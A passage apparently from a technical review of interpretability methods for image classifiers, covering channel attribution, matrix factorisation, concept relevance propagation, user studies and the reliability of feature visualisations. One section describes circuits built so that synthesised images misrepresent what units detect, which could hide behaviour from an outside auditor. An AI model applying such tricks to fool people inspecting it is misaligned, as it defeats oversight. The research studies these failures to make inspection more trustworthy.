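Channels often fire together, so a reader can look at groups of them instead. Olah and colleagues form the groups by matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by a few patterns. In a simplified photograph of a dog with three positions and three channels, the activations might be:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 2 | 0 |
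| Body | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. A "dog" group combines two parts floppy ear with one part fur, with a strength of 2 at the head and 1 at the body. A "grass" group contains only the grass channel, with a strength of 3 on the lawn. Each group has a heatmap of its strengths and a picture, which a program can synthesise by maximising the group's combination of channels.

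For the real block, the table has 196 positions and 528 channels, or 103,488 activations. Six groups could describe it approximately with only 4,344 numbers. Olah and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, in which no group can have a negative strength or contain a negative amount of a channel. This makes the approximation less efficient, but they found the groups more meaningful.

Scoring a group works the same way as scoring a channel. If the gradient of the "Labrador" logit is 0.5 for floppy ear, −0.2 for fur and 0 for grass at every position, the dog group scores 3 × (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2) = 2.4 and the grass group scores 0. But the score of 2.4 does not show that the fur channel lowered the logit by 0.6.

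The groups summarise what the network detected if the program factorises activations, what would change the output if it factorises gradients, and what caused the output if it factorises attributions. The article's main example uses activations, so a large group can have little to do with the output. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on grass, where a grass group may be needed to describe the activations but not to recognise the dog. They therefore score the groups separately, by feeding the reconstructed activations to the upper layers and attributing the output to the groups' strengths.

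The groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also apply to only one photograph. Fel, Boutin and colleagues find groups for a whole class at once, and compare three ways of doing it on ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images for each class. K-means assigns each set of activations to a single group, so it can't describe an image as a mixture. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative amounts, which are hard to interpret. Non-negative factorisation falls between them. On ResNet-50, they measured how badly each method reconstructed the activations and how much its groups changed when it saw different images:

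| Method | Reconstruction error | Change in groups |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Because the groups are shared, we can see which one mattered most in each photograph of a class. For lemons, the texture of the peel mattered most in 90% of the images. Where a pile of round yellow objects mattered most, the network was right only 40% of the time. The method also offers explanations for mistakes, such as the network calling an orange a lemon because of its peel and a cathedral roof a lemon because of its wedge shape. A public website, Lens, has these results for every ImageNet class.

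Someone still has to look at the images to decide that a group means "peel". Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, 2026) object that one group can highlight the body of a guitar in one image and the fretboard in another. Their method instead starts with a language model, which proposes 25 visual terms for a class. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, then estimates where in each image each term applies. The method fixes these estimates as the groups' strengths and finds the combinations of channels that, at those strengths, best reproduce the activations.

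They compared it with FACE, a factorisation method that also tries to preserve the classifier's output, on 500 ImageNet classes. The named groups did slightly better when the test restored the most important groups one by one (0.973 against 0.952) and worse when it removed them (0.902 against 0.939). For an individual photograph, however, the method ranks the named groups by each group's share of the reconstructed activations. This share measures how much of the layer's activity a group describes, so the top-ranked group may not have the largest effect on the label.

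### The sports car's hard top

Leino and colleagues chose units by influence but used a different method to show what those units responded to in the sports car photograph. They measured how strongly each pixel affected each unit and scaled the photograph's pixels by the result. In this way they identified the wheel and the side of the car, and the hard top in the comparison with "convertible".

Such a display shows only what drove a unit in one photograph. The area around a hard top also contains curved edges, glass and reflections, and the display can't show which of these features drives the unit. Leino and colleagues repeated the comparison on several cars, and in most of them the highlighted area was again the top. That makes the hard top a more likely explanation, but a synthesised image for the same unit would be a useful check.

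Leino and colleagues call the reduced networks described earlier "class experts", because each keeps only the units chosen for one class. Choosing units by influence gave the highest recall, meaning the share of a class's images recognised, even for classes that the full network handled better than chainsaws:

| Class | Whole network | Chosen by influence | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
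| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

A network can improve when it loses most of a layer, because its answer is the class with the highest output, and removing units that support other classes can put the right class first. An expert's high recall therefore shows that its units are sufficient to recognise the class, but the full network may also depend on other units.

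The six-step procedure can't be fully applied to the experts, because they use a fully connected layer. Its units have no positions, so there is no activation heatmap to lay over the photograph. To show which part of the photograph such a unit responded to, a researcher has to trace it back to the pixels, as Leino and colleagues did for the car.

### A learned mask over channels

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, replaced the scores with a search for a set of channels that is sufficient for the label. They used the same 528-channel block of GoogLeNet. Their mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each channel, and the program multiplies the channel's activations by that number before running the upper layers. It then adjusts the mask to maximise

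class logit − λ × (penalty for keeping the wrong number of channels)

To compute the penalty, the program sorts the mask's values and compares them with the ideal list of zeros and ones. If the aim is to keep two of four channels, the ideal list is 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 becomes 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 after sorting, and the sum of squared differences is 0.10. A large λ pushes the sum towards zero, so the final mask is nearly all zeros and ones.

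Fong and colleagues repeat the search for 21 sizes, from one channel to all 528, and choose the smallest mask that gives a logit at least as high as the original. In one example this took 25 channels, less than 5% of the layer. At 300 steps per size, the search takes up to 6,300 steps for one photograph, while gradient × activation needs one backward pass.

The search tests channels in combination, which single scores can't do, but its result can mislead. In the earlier example y = min(z₁ + z₂, 1), where both channels are at 1, either channel alone gives the full output. A mask limited to one channel would keep one of them arbitrarily, and the other would look unimportant. The mask can also raise the class logit by removing channels that lower it, so the kept channels may be sufficient only because those channels are gone.

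A list of 25 channel numbers means nothing to a reader, as Fong and colleagues point out. An important region of a photograph is something people can look at, but an important channel needs a picture. They use feature inversion, which searches for an image whose activations match a given block as closely as possible, measured by the product

(mask × activations of the photograph) · (activations of the new image)

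One image is made from all the photograph's activations and another from the masked activations, which keep only the important channels. Comparing the two shows which features remain after masking.

This gives one picture for all 25 channels, so it doesn't show which channel supplied which part. The picture also has to be made again for every photograph, whereas the picture of a single channel can be stored. To find channels that matter for a whole class, Fong and colleagues average the masks over its validation images and take the channel with the highest average. The two channels they display look highly specific to their classes, but two examples are too few to show how often that happens.

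### Current tools and vision transformers

Fong and colleagues released their code as a library called TorchRay, and Captum also covers the scoring step. Some newer tools leave out attribution. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes one that summarises each channel's response to each image as a single number and ranks the channels by how well they separate the classes. Clicking on a number shows where in that image the channel fired.

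In the last convolutional block of Inception v3, the two top-ranked channels fired consistently for tiger sharks. Such patterns are useful for finding mislabelled images or classes that the network confuses. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also conclude that a channel with no consistent class pattern doesn't contribute to the task, but the ablation experiments on selectivity give good reason to doubt this.

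*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that vision transformers have no single equivalent of a convolutional network's feature map. Researchers have scored image patch activations, attention maps that describe how patches draw on each other, and several other quantities, so two papers that both report Grad-CAM may have scored different things.

Much recent work scores learned features instead. A transcoder is a small network trained to predict the output of one step of a transformer's calculation, using only a few active features at a time. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. Chen and colleagues trained a version that works across layers, with 6,144 features. For a single image, they compute gradient × activation between features, sum the results over patches, and keep the features that contribute most to the logit. They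 then show each feature's top-activating images and a map of where it fired, as in their school-bus example.

They also rank features for a whole class, using the transcoder's weights and how often the features fire together. To check this ranking, they replaced the top ten features with their average activations and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes. They used CLIP, DINO (trained on images without labels), and a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels:

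| Network | Original accuracy | Ten random features replaced | Top ten replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Chen and colleagues also tried to stop a classifier based on CLIP from using the background to tell landbirds from waterbirds. They found one set of features that mattered for images with water backgrounds and another for images with land backgrounds, then removed the features that appeared in only one set. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Nobody had to look at a picture to choose the features, so the result supports the scoring step but doesn't show whether people would interpret the features correctly. Chen and colleagues note that interpretation still requires human inspection, and that their method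 captures the transformer's attention steps only indirectly.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) use words in place of pictures. They study how CLIP and DINO recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in an icon of a burning face. Starting from the logit, they trace the positive contributions backwards and divide the credit in proportion. If two features contribute 3 and 1 to the logit, they receive 75% and 25% of the credit, and each feature's share is then divided among the features before it. This method leaves out features that lowered the logit.

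To name a feature, Ding and colleagues check which annotated concepts tend to be present when it fires, then keep only the names of things in the current image. A feature that responds to both red and circles gets the label "red" if the image has no circles. This makes the labels easier to read, but it can hide mistakes. If the feature fired because the network wrongly detected a circle, the label would still be "red". They also intervened on the intermediate features and found that these affect the recognition of abstract concepts.

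Choosing features by their activity is still common. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examined features by activation strength and class selectivity before suppressing some of them to see how the aircraft classifier's logits changed. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared selection methods more directly, in image generators that tend to give objects a particular colour. Features chosen by attribution corrected the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than features chosen because they fired together. On one generator, however, the features chosen by attribution destroyed a third of the objects. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still work out the final explanation from the attribution graph.

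The heatmap in step 6 can mislead even when the score is right. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and published them in an online demonstration. They ranked the features for each task by multiplying each feature's average activation by its weight in a simple classifier on top of the network. The same features ranked differently for different tasks. The top 50 for outlining objects all responded to edges and boundaries, while classification used a much wider range of features.

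For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features fired everywhere except on the animal, but stopped firing when the animal was removed from the image. The feature therefore seems to signal that the animal is present somewhere else in the image. Fel, Wang and colleagues found this by hiding parts of the image and checking which ones the feature depended on. A heatmap of where the feature fired can't replace this test, because a reader would probably conclude from it that the network relied on the background.

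## Can one method answer both questions at once?

When a researcher scores channels and then looks up their pictures, the score is specific to one output, but the picture is the same for any output. Several methods build the score into the picture, so that it shows what a channel responds to when its response affects that output. Such a picture is useful, but it covers less than an ordinary feature visualisation.

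### Following relevance through one channel

The best-known of these methods is concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. It extends an older attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP treats the value of a logit as an amount of credit, called relevance, and shares it among the units in the layer below. Each of those units shares its portion among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. In the basic rule, the share that unit j passes down to unit i is

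(aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the lower unit's activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two units, zⱼ is the sum of all such products feeding unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. Suppose a unit has relevance 10, and three lower units add 4, 2 and −1 to its total of 5. They receive 8, 4 and −2, which again add up to 10. The relevance in each layer therefore has roughly the same total as the logit, and a channel's relevance is the sum over its positions.

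In a network made of weighted sums, max-pooling and ReLUs, the basic relevance propagation rule gives the same result as gradient × input, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie*. By the same argument, applied to the layers above a hidden channel, the channel's relevance equals its gradient × activation.

Concept relevance propagation adds a filter to the backward pass of LRP. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, then passes that channel's relevance back to the pixels. The resulting map shows which pixels contributed to the logit through that channel. If the "dog" logit is 10, and the fur, snout and eye channels have relevance 5, 3 and 2, the fur map sums to 5 and the three maps add up to the ordinary LRP map.

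The ordinary map can make a less relevant channel look more important. If the fur channel's relevance of 5 is spread over 5,000 pixels, each gets 0.001, while an eye channel's relevance of 2 on 100 pixels gives each 0.02. The eye is then 20 times as bright, although fur counted for more than twice as much. Achtibat and colleagues' dog photograph shows this effect. In another photograph, of a woodpecker called a northern flicker, the ordinary map is strongest at the head. The separate maps show that a red-spot channel and a black-eye channel mattered there, and that two channels for dotted textures mattered on the torso.

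The backward pass can also start at the channel's own activation instead of at a logit. The map then shows which pixels drove the channel, and the layers above have no influence on it. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses the same software to produce both kinds of map, which answer separate questions, for a network that reads genetic sequences and has one output per cell type. Maps that start at an output show which parts of the sequence affected that output through a given unit. Maps that start at the unit's activation show what the unit detects regardless of cell type.

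### Choosing examples by relevance

A map shows where a channel's evidence is but not what the channel detects, so Achtibat and colleagues add example photographs. They choose photographs on which the channel is most relevant to an output, rather than the usual ones that activate it most, and call this method relevance maximisation. By default the output is the photograph's true class, but a researcher can pick any class.

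Suppose a channel responds to red, and take its relevance to be gradient × activation:

| Photograph | Activation | Gradient for "strawberry" | Relevance to "strawberry" | Gradient for "hen" | Relevance to "hen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wall | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Strawberries | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Hen with a red comb | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The red wall is the best example by activation, the strawberries are the best by relevance to "strawberry", and the hen is the best by relevance to "hen". The activations don't depend on the class, but the gradients do, so each class has its own set of examples.

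A channel in a late layer of VGG-16 behaves much like this. The classes that relied on it most were "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", and its examples for those classes show red berries, red stripes and the red flesh on a hen's head. Separating the examples by class also makes the channel easier to interpret, because the sets have almost nothing in common except red.

Choosing examples by activation and by relevance can give quite different impressions of a channel. For channel 350 in another late layer of VGG-16, the top-activating photographs show brightly coloured cars and coarse-textured vegetables. The photographs with the highest relevance are mostly grey and come mainly from the classes "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The network seems to use the channel's response to coarse texture mainly for recognising reptiles. On the alligator photograph with the highest relevance,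 the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. On the ambulance photograph that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

While examining a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, Achtibat and colleagues found that channel 361 in a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation was among the most relevant in the watermarked region. The channel's top-activating photographs include spider webs and whiskers, which suggests that it detects thin white lines, but its most relevant photographs mostly show written characters. The researchers then looked for other classes that relied on the channel and found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The network had learned from its training data to treat the watermark as evidence for all these classes.

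The researchers also switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The network could still recognise the safe, so the watermark helped but was not essential. The "puma" and "spider web" classes also rely on channel 361, to detect whiskers and threads, so deleting it to remove the shortcut might make the network worse at recognising them.

Relevance can also separate channels that look alike. Achtibat and colleagues grouped channels by how similarly they fired, and found four that responded to buttons and keys. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons supported the correct label, and a channel for rectangular keyboard keys counted against it. For a photograph of a laptop, these effects were almost reversed. The remaining channel contributed little in either case but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". An engineer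 looking only at activations might have merged the four as duplicates.

When scores were summed over positions in VGG-16, the two methods' example sets for a channel overlapped by less than 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Low overlap means little in early layers, because thousands of photographs contain something like a red stripe and the methods may pick different ones.

Choosing photographs by relevance was also less sensitive to how the program reduces a channel to one number. For one channel, the photographs with the highest total activation showed maritime scenes, but those with the highest activation at any single position mostly showed dogs' legs. Both sets chosen by relevance showed maritime scenes. Achtibat and colleagues take this stability as an advantage, but it may come from restricting the set to the classes where the channel counts. It doesn't show that the dogs' legs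 are a mistake, since the channel did fire on them.

### What the user study tested

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method on people recruited online, who did not need any background in AI. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions on images with the border and judged whether it had affected the prediction. Each of five explanation methods had its own group of 25 people. Guessing would give 50% in both columns:

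| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Channel maps with relevance-chosen examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Plain LRP and another attribution method, SHAP, fell between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident in their answers, at about 77%, although they did little better than chance. People who saw the new explanations were almost as confident but rated them the least clear, perhaps because they had more to take in.

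The study is good evidence that channel maps with examples help people more than a single heatmap does. It doesn't show that examples chosen by relevance are better than top-activating ones, because no group saw the same channel maps with top-activating examples. Participants also knew which flaw to look for, which is easier than noticing an unexpected shortcut such as the watermark.

### Relevance inside a synthesised image

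Synthesised images can also take relevance into account. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) do this in *VITAL*, which replaces activation maximisation with distribution matching. They collect real image patches that strongly activate the chosen unit and record the activations they produce in the layers below it. They then adjust a synthetic image until the activations it produces in those layers have a similar distribution.

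To compare two distributions, the program sorts both sets of values and pairs them in order. Suppose a channel has activations 1, 9 and 5 on the synthetic image and 2, 4 and 3 on the real patches. The pairs are 1 with 2, 5 with 3, and 9 with 4, and the average squared difference is (1 + 4 + 25)/3 = 10. The largest error comes from the 9, so the optimiser lowers that activation. Activation maximisation doesn't penalise activations for being too high, which is one reason its images tend to repeat the same pattern everywhere.

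Matching activations alone would also copy things that merely accompany the feature. If most photographs of a bird's beak contain grass, the synthetic image might contain grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each lower-layer activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, computed with LRP. In their example of a unit that detects ears, one lower-layer channel fires on the ears and another on the background, but only the ear channel is relevant to the unit.

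For a hidden unit, these relevance scores start at the unit itself, so the layers above it don't affect the scores. VITAL uses attribution to make a better picture of what the unit responds to, but it doesn't show whether that response matters to the output.

### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

Melander and colleagues used a method called contribution decomposition to choose which channels to remove to stop ResNet-50 recognising "black widow" and other classes. The method starts with a table that has a row for each channel of a hidden layer and a column for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Each entry is the channel's contribution to that photograph's highest logit. A sparse autoencoder then learns to reproduce the positive contributions.

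The autoencoder learns a dictionary of modes. A mode is a list of non-negative weights, one per channel, and describes channels that tend to contribute together. For each photograph, the autoencoder gives every mode a loading, sets loadings below a threshold to zero, and approximates the contributions by

contributions ≈ Σ loading × mode

The standard dictionary had three times as many modes as the layer had channels. For comparison, Melander and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on activations. The autoencoders accounted for about 85% of the variance in contributions and 84% in activations, so a poor fit in one doesn't explain the differences between the two sets of modes.

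Contributions were more concentrated than activations even before this step. To measure concentration, Melander and colleagues used the Hoyer index, which for n channels is

(√n − S/L) / (√n − 1)

where S is the sum of the absolute values and L is the square root of the sum of squares. Four channels with values 2, 2, 2 and 2 score 0, values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 score 1, and values of 6, 2, 0 and 0 score about 0.74. In ResNet-50, the score for contributions rose with depth.

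Melander and colleagues also suggest why channels in early layers tend to make both large positive and large negative contributions. Early features, such as edges, are strongly correlated across space, and a channel may need both signs to remove the redundancy. Some retinal cells work similarly, with light at the centre and light in the surroundings having opposite effects.

Next they checked how closely each mode's loadings tracked each of the 1,000 classes. Modes from contributions tracked the classes more closely than modes from activations, especially in the middle layers, and more closely than single channels. The training used no class labels, but each contribution was to the logit of the class the network had predicted. Most panda photographs therefore have the "panda" logit as their target, and that alone would tend to make their contributions look alike.

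The ablation tests are stronger evidence because they measure the effect on the network's accuracy, and contributions again did better than activations. Keeping only the main channels of the mode that best matched a class produced a network that recognised that class and little else. The ablations became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of ResNet-50's blocks, which may mean that the network starts to represent categories differently there. Melander and colleagues also combined all the modes that tracked dogs in general. Removing the channels of those modes in blocks 12 to 15 stopped the network from recognising dogs and left most other classes largely unaffected.

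To show what a mode responds to, they map the pixels that act through its main channels. The value for pixel i is

xᵢ × Σ (∂y/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the pixel's value, y is the output, and the sum runs over the activations h of the chosen channels at every position. If a pixel has value 0.5 and acts through two activations, with products of 2 × 0.4 and −1 × 0.2, its value on the map is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. For two modes associated with violins, the maps picked out shiny wood and hands, and did so in photographs from other classes too.

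These maps use the gradient at the photograph, because repeating the calculation along the path of integrated gradients would take a lot of computation. The score used to select the channels is therefore calculated differently from the score used to draw the maps. The two scores agree if the network behaves linearly along the path, but may differ if a channel has saturated.

The method worked less well on the vision transformer ViT-B. Melander and colleagues examined the running representation that each block passes to the next, and two kinds of layer inside the blocks. Attention layers exchange information between patches, and MLP layers process each patch separately.

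| Comparison of contributions with activations | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in fewer channels? | Yes | Yes |
| Do their modes track classes better? | Yes, especially in middle layers | No, for the running representation and attention layers |
| Do their modes guide ablation better? | Yes | Yes, but ablation has less effect overall |

In the deeper half of ViT-B, removing the activation modes for a class from the running representation hurt other classes more than the class itself. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the units' effects matched what they represent.

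The weakness on ViT-B comes partly from the model's structure. Removing an entire MLP or attention layer from one block lowers performance by only about 10%, because the running representation bypasses that layer, so removing selected channels within it could not lower performance much further. Treating patches as positions may also not suit a transformer. The ablation tests were small, with ten random classes per trial and ten photographs per class.

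Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, build influence into the autoencoder in another way. They still train it to reproduce activations, but use gradients to help choose which few features stay active for each input. Ordinary training tends to neglect features that have small activations but strong effects on the output. With the same number of active features, their version preserved more of the original network's performance, and its features were on average better for steering the network's behaviour.

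### Does a unit's meaning include its use?

One view is that a unit's effect on the output is part of what the unit means. Achtibat and colleagues ask which inputs the network uses a unit for in practice. They point out that an image, such as an adversarial one in the extreme case, can activate a unit strongly without being typical of its function. Olmo and colleagues similarly describe features as both representing the input and acting on what follows. On this view, "thin white lines" is an incomplete description of channel 361, because the network mostly uses those lines to find text.

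The main objection is that examples chosen by relevance depend on the output as well as the channel. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) sets out what each of Achtibat and colleagues' procedures computes. A channel's relevance score involves the channel and an output, relevance maximisation finds the input with the highest such score, and a channel's map involves the pixels, the channel and the output. If someone retrains the final classifier for a new task, they have to select the relevance-chosen examples again, while the top-activating ones stay the same.

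Nor does relevance merge the two questions completely, because it is still a product of two parts. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, make the parts explicit. They look for directions, meaning weighted combinations of channels, that are as relevant as possible to the output. For a single direction u, the relevance is

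(u·a) × (u·c)

where a is the list of activations and c describes how the output responds to changes in them. For gradient × activation, c is the gradient. A relevance of 8 could come from an activation of 8 and a response of 1, or from an activation of 2 and a response of 4. A photograph of the first kind is a good example of what the unit detects. A photograph of the second kind may contain only a faint trace of it, in a context where the output happened to be very sensitive.

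Examples chosen by relevance also may not show everything that triggers a unit. Someone who saw only the written characters for channel 361 would not expect it to fire on a spider web, and so might not predict mistakes in which a few white threads in a new photograph raise the logit for "safe". If all the examples come from one class, they have more in common than the feature. Photographs chosen for "strawberry" will nearly all contain strawberries, so a reader can't tell whether the channel detects red, seeds or leaves. Comparing sets from several classes helps, as it did for the red channel.

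The examples also inherit any errors in the importance score. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP and similar methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and found that most variants gave nearly the same map whichever logit they explained. Many of these variants pass down only positive shares of relevance, and repeating this over many layers evens out differences in where the relevance started. Suppose each of two units passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. Over three layers, the left unit's share is 60%, 52% and 50.4% if all the relevance starts on the left, and 40%, 48% and 49.6% if it all starts on the right.

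The basic rule avoids this problem because it also passes down negative shares. But its maps are noisy, and practitioners often mix rules. Sixt and colleagues tested a mixture that uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and another rule in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers could then make whole regions of the map brighter or dimmer but could not change the detail within them. The mixture didn't solve the problem in ResNet-50.

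For channel scores, this would mean the ranking of channels at a given position in an early layer is nearly the same for every class. A set of examples for "strawberry" would then be less specific to strawberries than it appears. Late layers are less affected because the relevance has passed through fewer steps, and most of Achtibat and colleagues' examples come from late layers. Sixt and colleagues found that gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, don't have this problem, though the choice of baseline can still change the scores.

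Examples chosen by relevance are better for finding out why a network gives a certain label, or whether it relies on a watermark. Top-activating examples are better for predicting when a channel will fire on new images, or for judging what else might change if an engineer removes it. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both sets, and a large difference between them is worth investigating. For channel 361, the top-activating examples showed webs and whiskers while the relevance-based examples showed letters, a difference that pointed to the watermarks.

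## Is the picture reliable once the right channel has been chosen?

Even if the attribution scores correctly identify the channel that raised the "Labrador retriever" logit the most, the reader's explanation still depends on that channel's picture. A better score can't correct a misleading picture, because ordinary feature visualisation doesn't use the score.

### Can people predict a channel's response from its picture?

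If a picture shows what activates a channel, people who have seen it should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the channel's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using channels from nine layers of GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered each part of it in turn with a square patch 90 pixels wide. They then showed participants the versions with the highest and lowest remaining activation and asked which activated the channel more.

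There were five groups of 50 participants. Four groups first saw nine reference images for the channel, with a different kind of image for each group, and the fifth saw none. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 68 ± 4% |
| Top-activating photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67% |
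| None | 60 ± 3% |

People who saw no reference images still beat chance, because the photograph itself contains clues. For example, covering the main object usually matters more than covering the sky. Always choosing the version with the main object uncovered would have scored 63%, only about five points below the score of people who saw the synthesised images.

Two of the researchers who designed the task took it themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the public, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Accuracy was high for a few channels with an obvious feature, such as a yellow and black pattern, and close to chance for many others.

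One defence of synthesised images is that people should view them with real examples, as Olah and colleagues do, because the examples make it easier to recognise what the synthesised images show. The mixed group, who saw five top-activating photographs and four synthesised images, did no better than people who saw only one kind. This is evidence against the defence, but only for this task, because every test photograph strongly activated the channel and a patch of fixed size is a crude way to separate, say, a dog from the ball beside it. Seeing both kinds may help more with photographs where the channel fires for an unexpected reason.

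In an earlier laboratory study, the same group had asked people which of two different photographs activated a unit more. Top-activating photographs helped people more than synthesised images did, and Zimmermann and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the study online.

### Pictures unrelated to what the unit does

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks whose synthesised images misrepresent what a unit responds to. They started with GoogLeNet's "feather" logit, whose synthesised image normally shows feathers, and added a small circuit. The circuit's output responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthesised image can show a donut.

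The trick works because activation maximisation starts from noise, and its images remain easy to tell from photographs at every step. The circuit uses the feather unit F, a donut unit D, and a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. In simplified form, with k as a large constant:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of a feather gives a value of 6 for the feather unit F, 1 for the donut unit D and 1 for E. Then B is 0 and C is 6, so A is 6, the same as F. During activation maximisation E is 0, which makes C zero and A equal to D. Raising A then raises the donut unit, and the image turns into a donut.

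Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to shuffle the pictures of the whole last layer. They could also make a logit's picture show the Mona Lisa by replacing the donut unit with a fixed pattern. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier occasionally mistakes one kind of image for the other.

Their other method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that synthesised images activate channels much more strongly than photographs do. They added units to a middle layer of ResNet-50 that stay at zero for every photograph and switch on only at these extreme activations. All 512 channels in the layer then had nearly identical pictures, while accuracy didn't change. Gradient × activation on a photograph wouldn't change either, because the added units output zero there and the layers above are the same. The scores would pick out the same channels as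 before, but each channel would have nearly the same wrong picture.

Someone has to alter the network to do this, perhaps a company hiding something from an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues say this scenario may rarely be plausible, and they treat the circuits as a proof of concept. It matters more whether ordinary networks have a similar problem.

To find out, they synthesised an image for each class logit in an unaltered GoogLeNet and compared the activations it produced, layer by layer, with those produced by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. For example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.5 in some layer, and photographs of a cat and an aeroplane correlate at 0.3, a synthesised cat that correlates at 0.32 with cat photographs scores 0.1.

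Scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A difference in the early layers is expected, since a synthesised image has unusual colours and textures. But some of the middle layers detect parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate many of the same channels there as a photograph of a cat. The synthesised image seems to activate the logit through different channels, which makes it a poor guide to how the network processes photographs. The test covered only logits, whose class is known in advance, so it's less clear how far the result applies to hidden channels.

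### When is a picture guaranteed to be informative?

Geirhos and colleagues also studied an ideal case where the method finds the exact images with the highest and lowest activations and reports both values. Someone then has to predict the activation for a new image. Without any pictures, the safest guess is halfway between the two values, which is off by at most half the range. They proved that, for units in neural networks, no way of using the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. The pictures can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the new activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

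A unit with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, shows the problem. Compare

0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The two units both have their highest value, 1, at (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 0), so their pictures are identical. But for the input (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Of the types of function considered, only constants and straight-line functions of a single input allow reliable predictions of the value. If the activation is known to change slowly enough, the pictures at least show which extreme a new image is closer to.

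This result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that pictures usually fail. It also describes plain maximisation, while real methods add regularisation. With a penalty on large pixel values, like the one Simonyan and colleagues used, the two units above would have different pictures, because each picture would be proportional to its unit's weights. This simple relationship doesn't hold for a unit deep in a network.

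Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples. Even that combination may be unreliable, since other researchers have shown that a unit's top dataset examples can be manipulated too.

### Channels that respond to several things

A picture can also mislead even when it correctly shows what excites a channel. A polysemantic channel responds to several unrelated things, and only one of them may be present in the photograph. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, which matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Its synthesised image mixes cauliflower patterns with parts of clocks. The channel may well deserve a high score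 on a photograph of a clock, but its picture will also show cauliflower.

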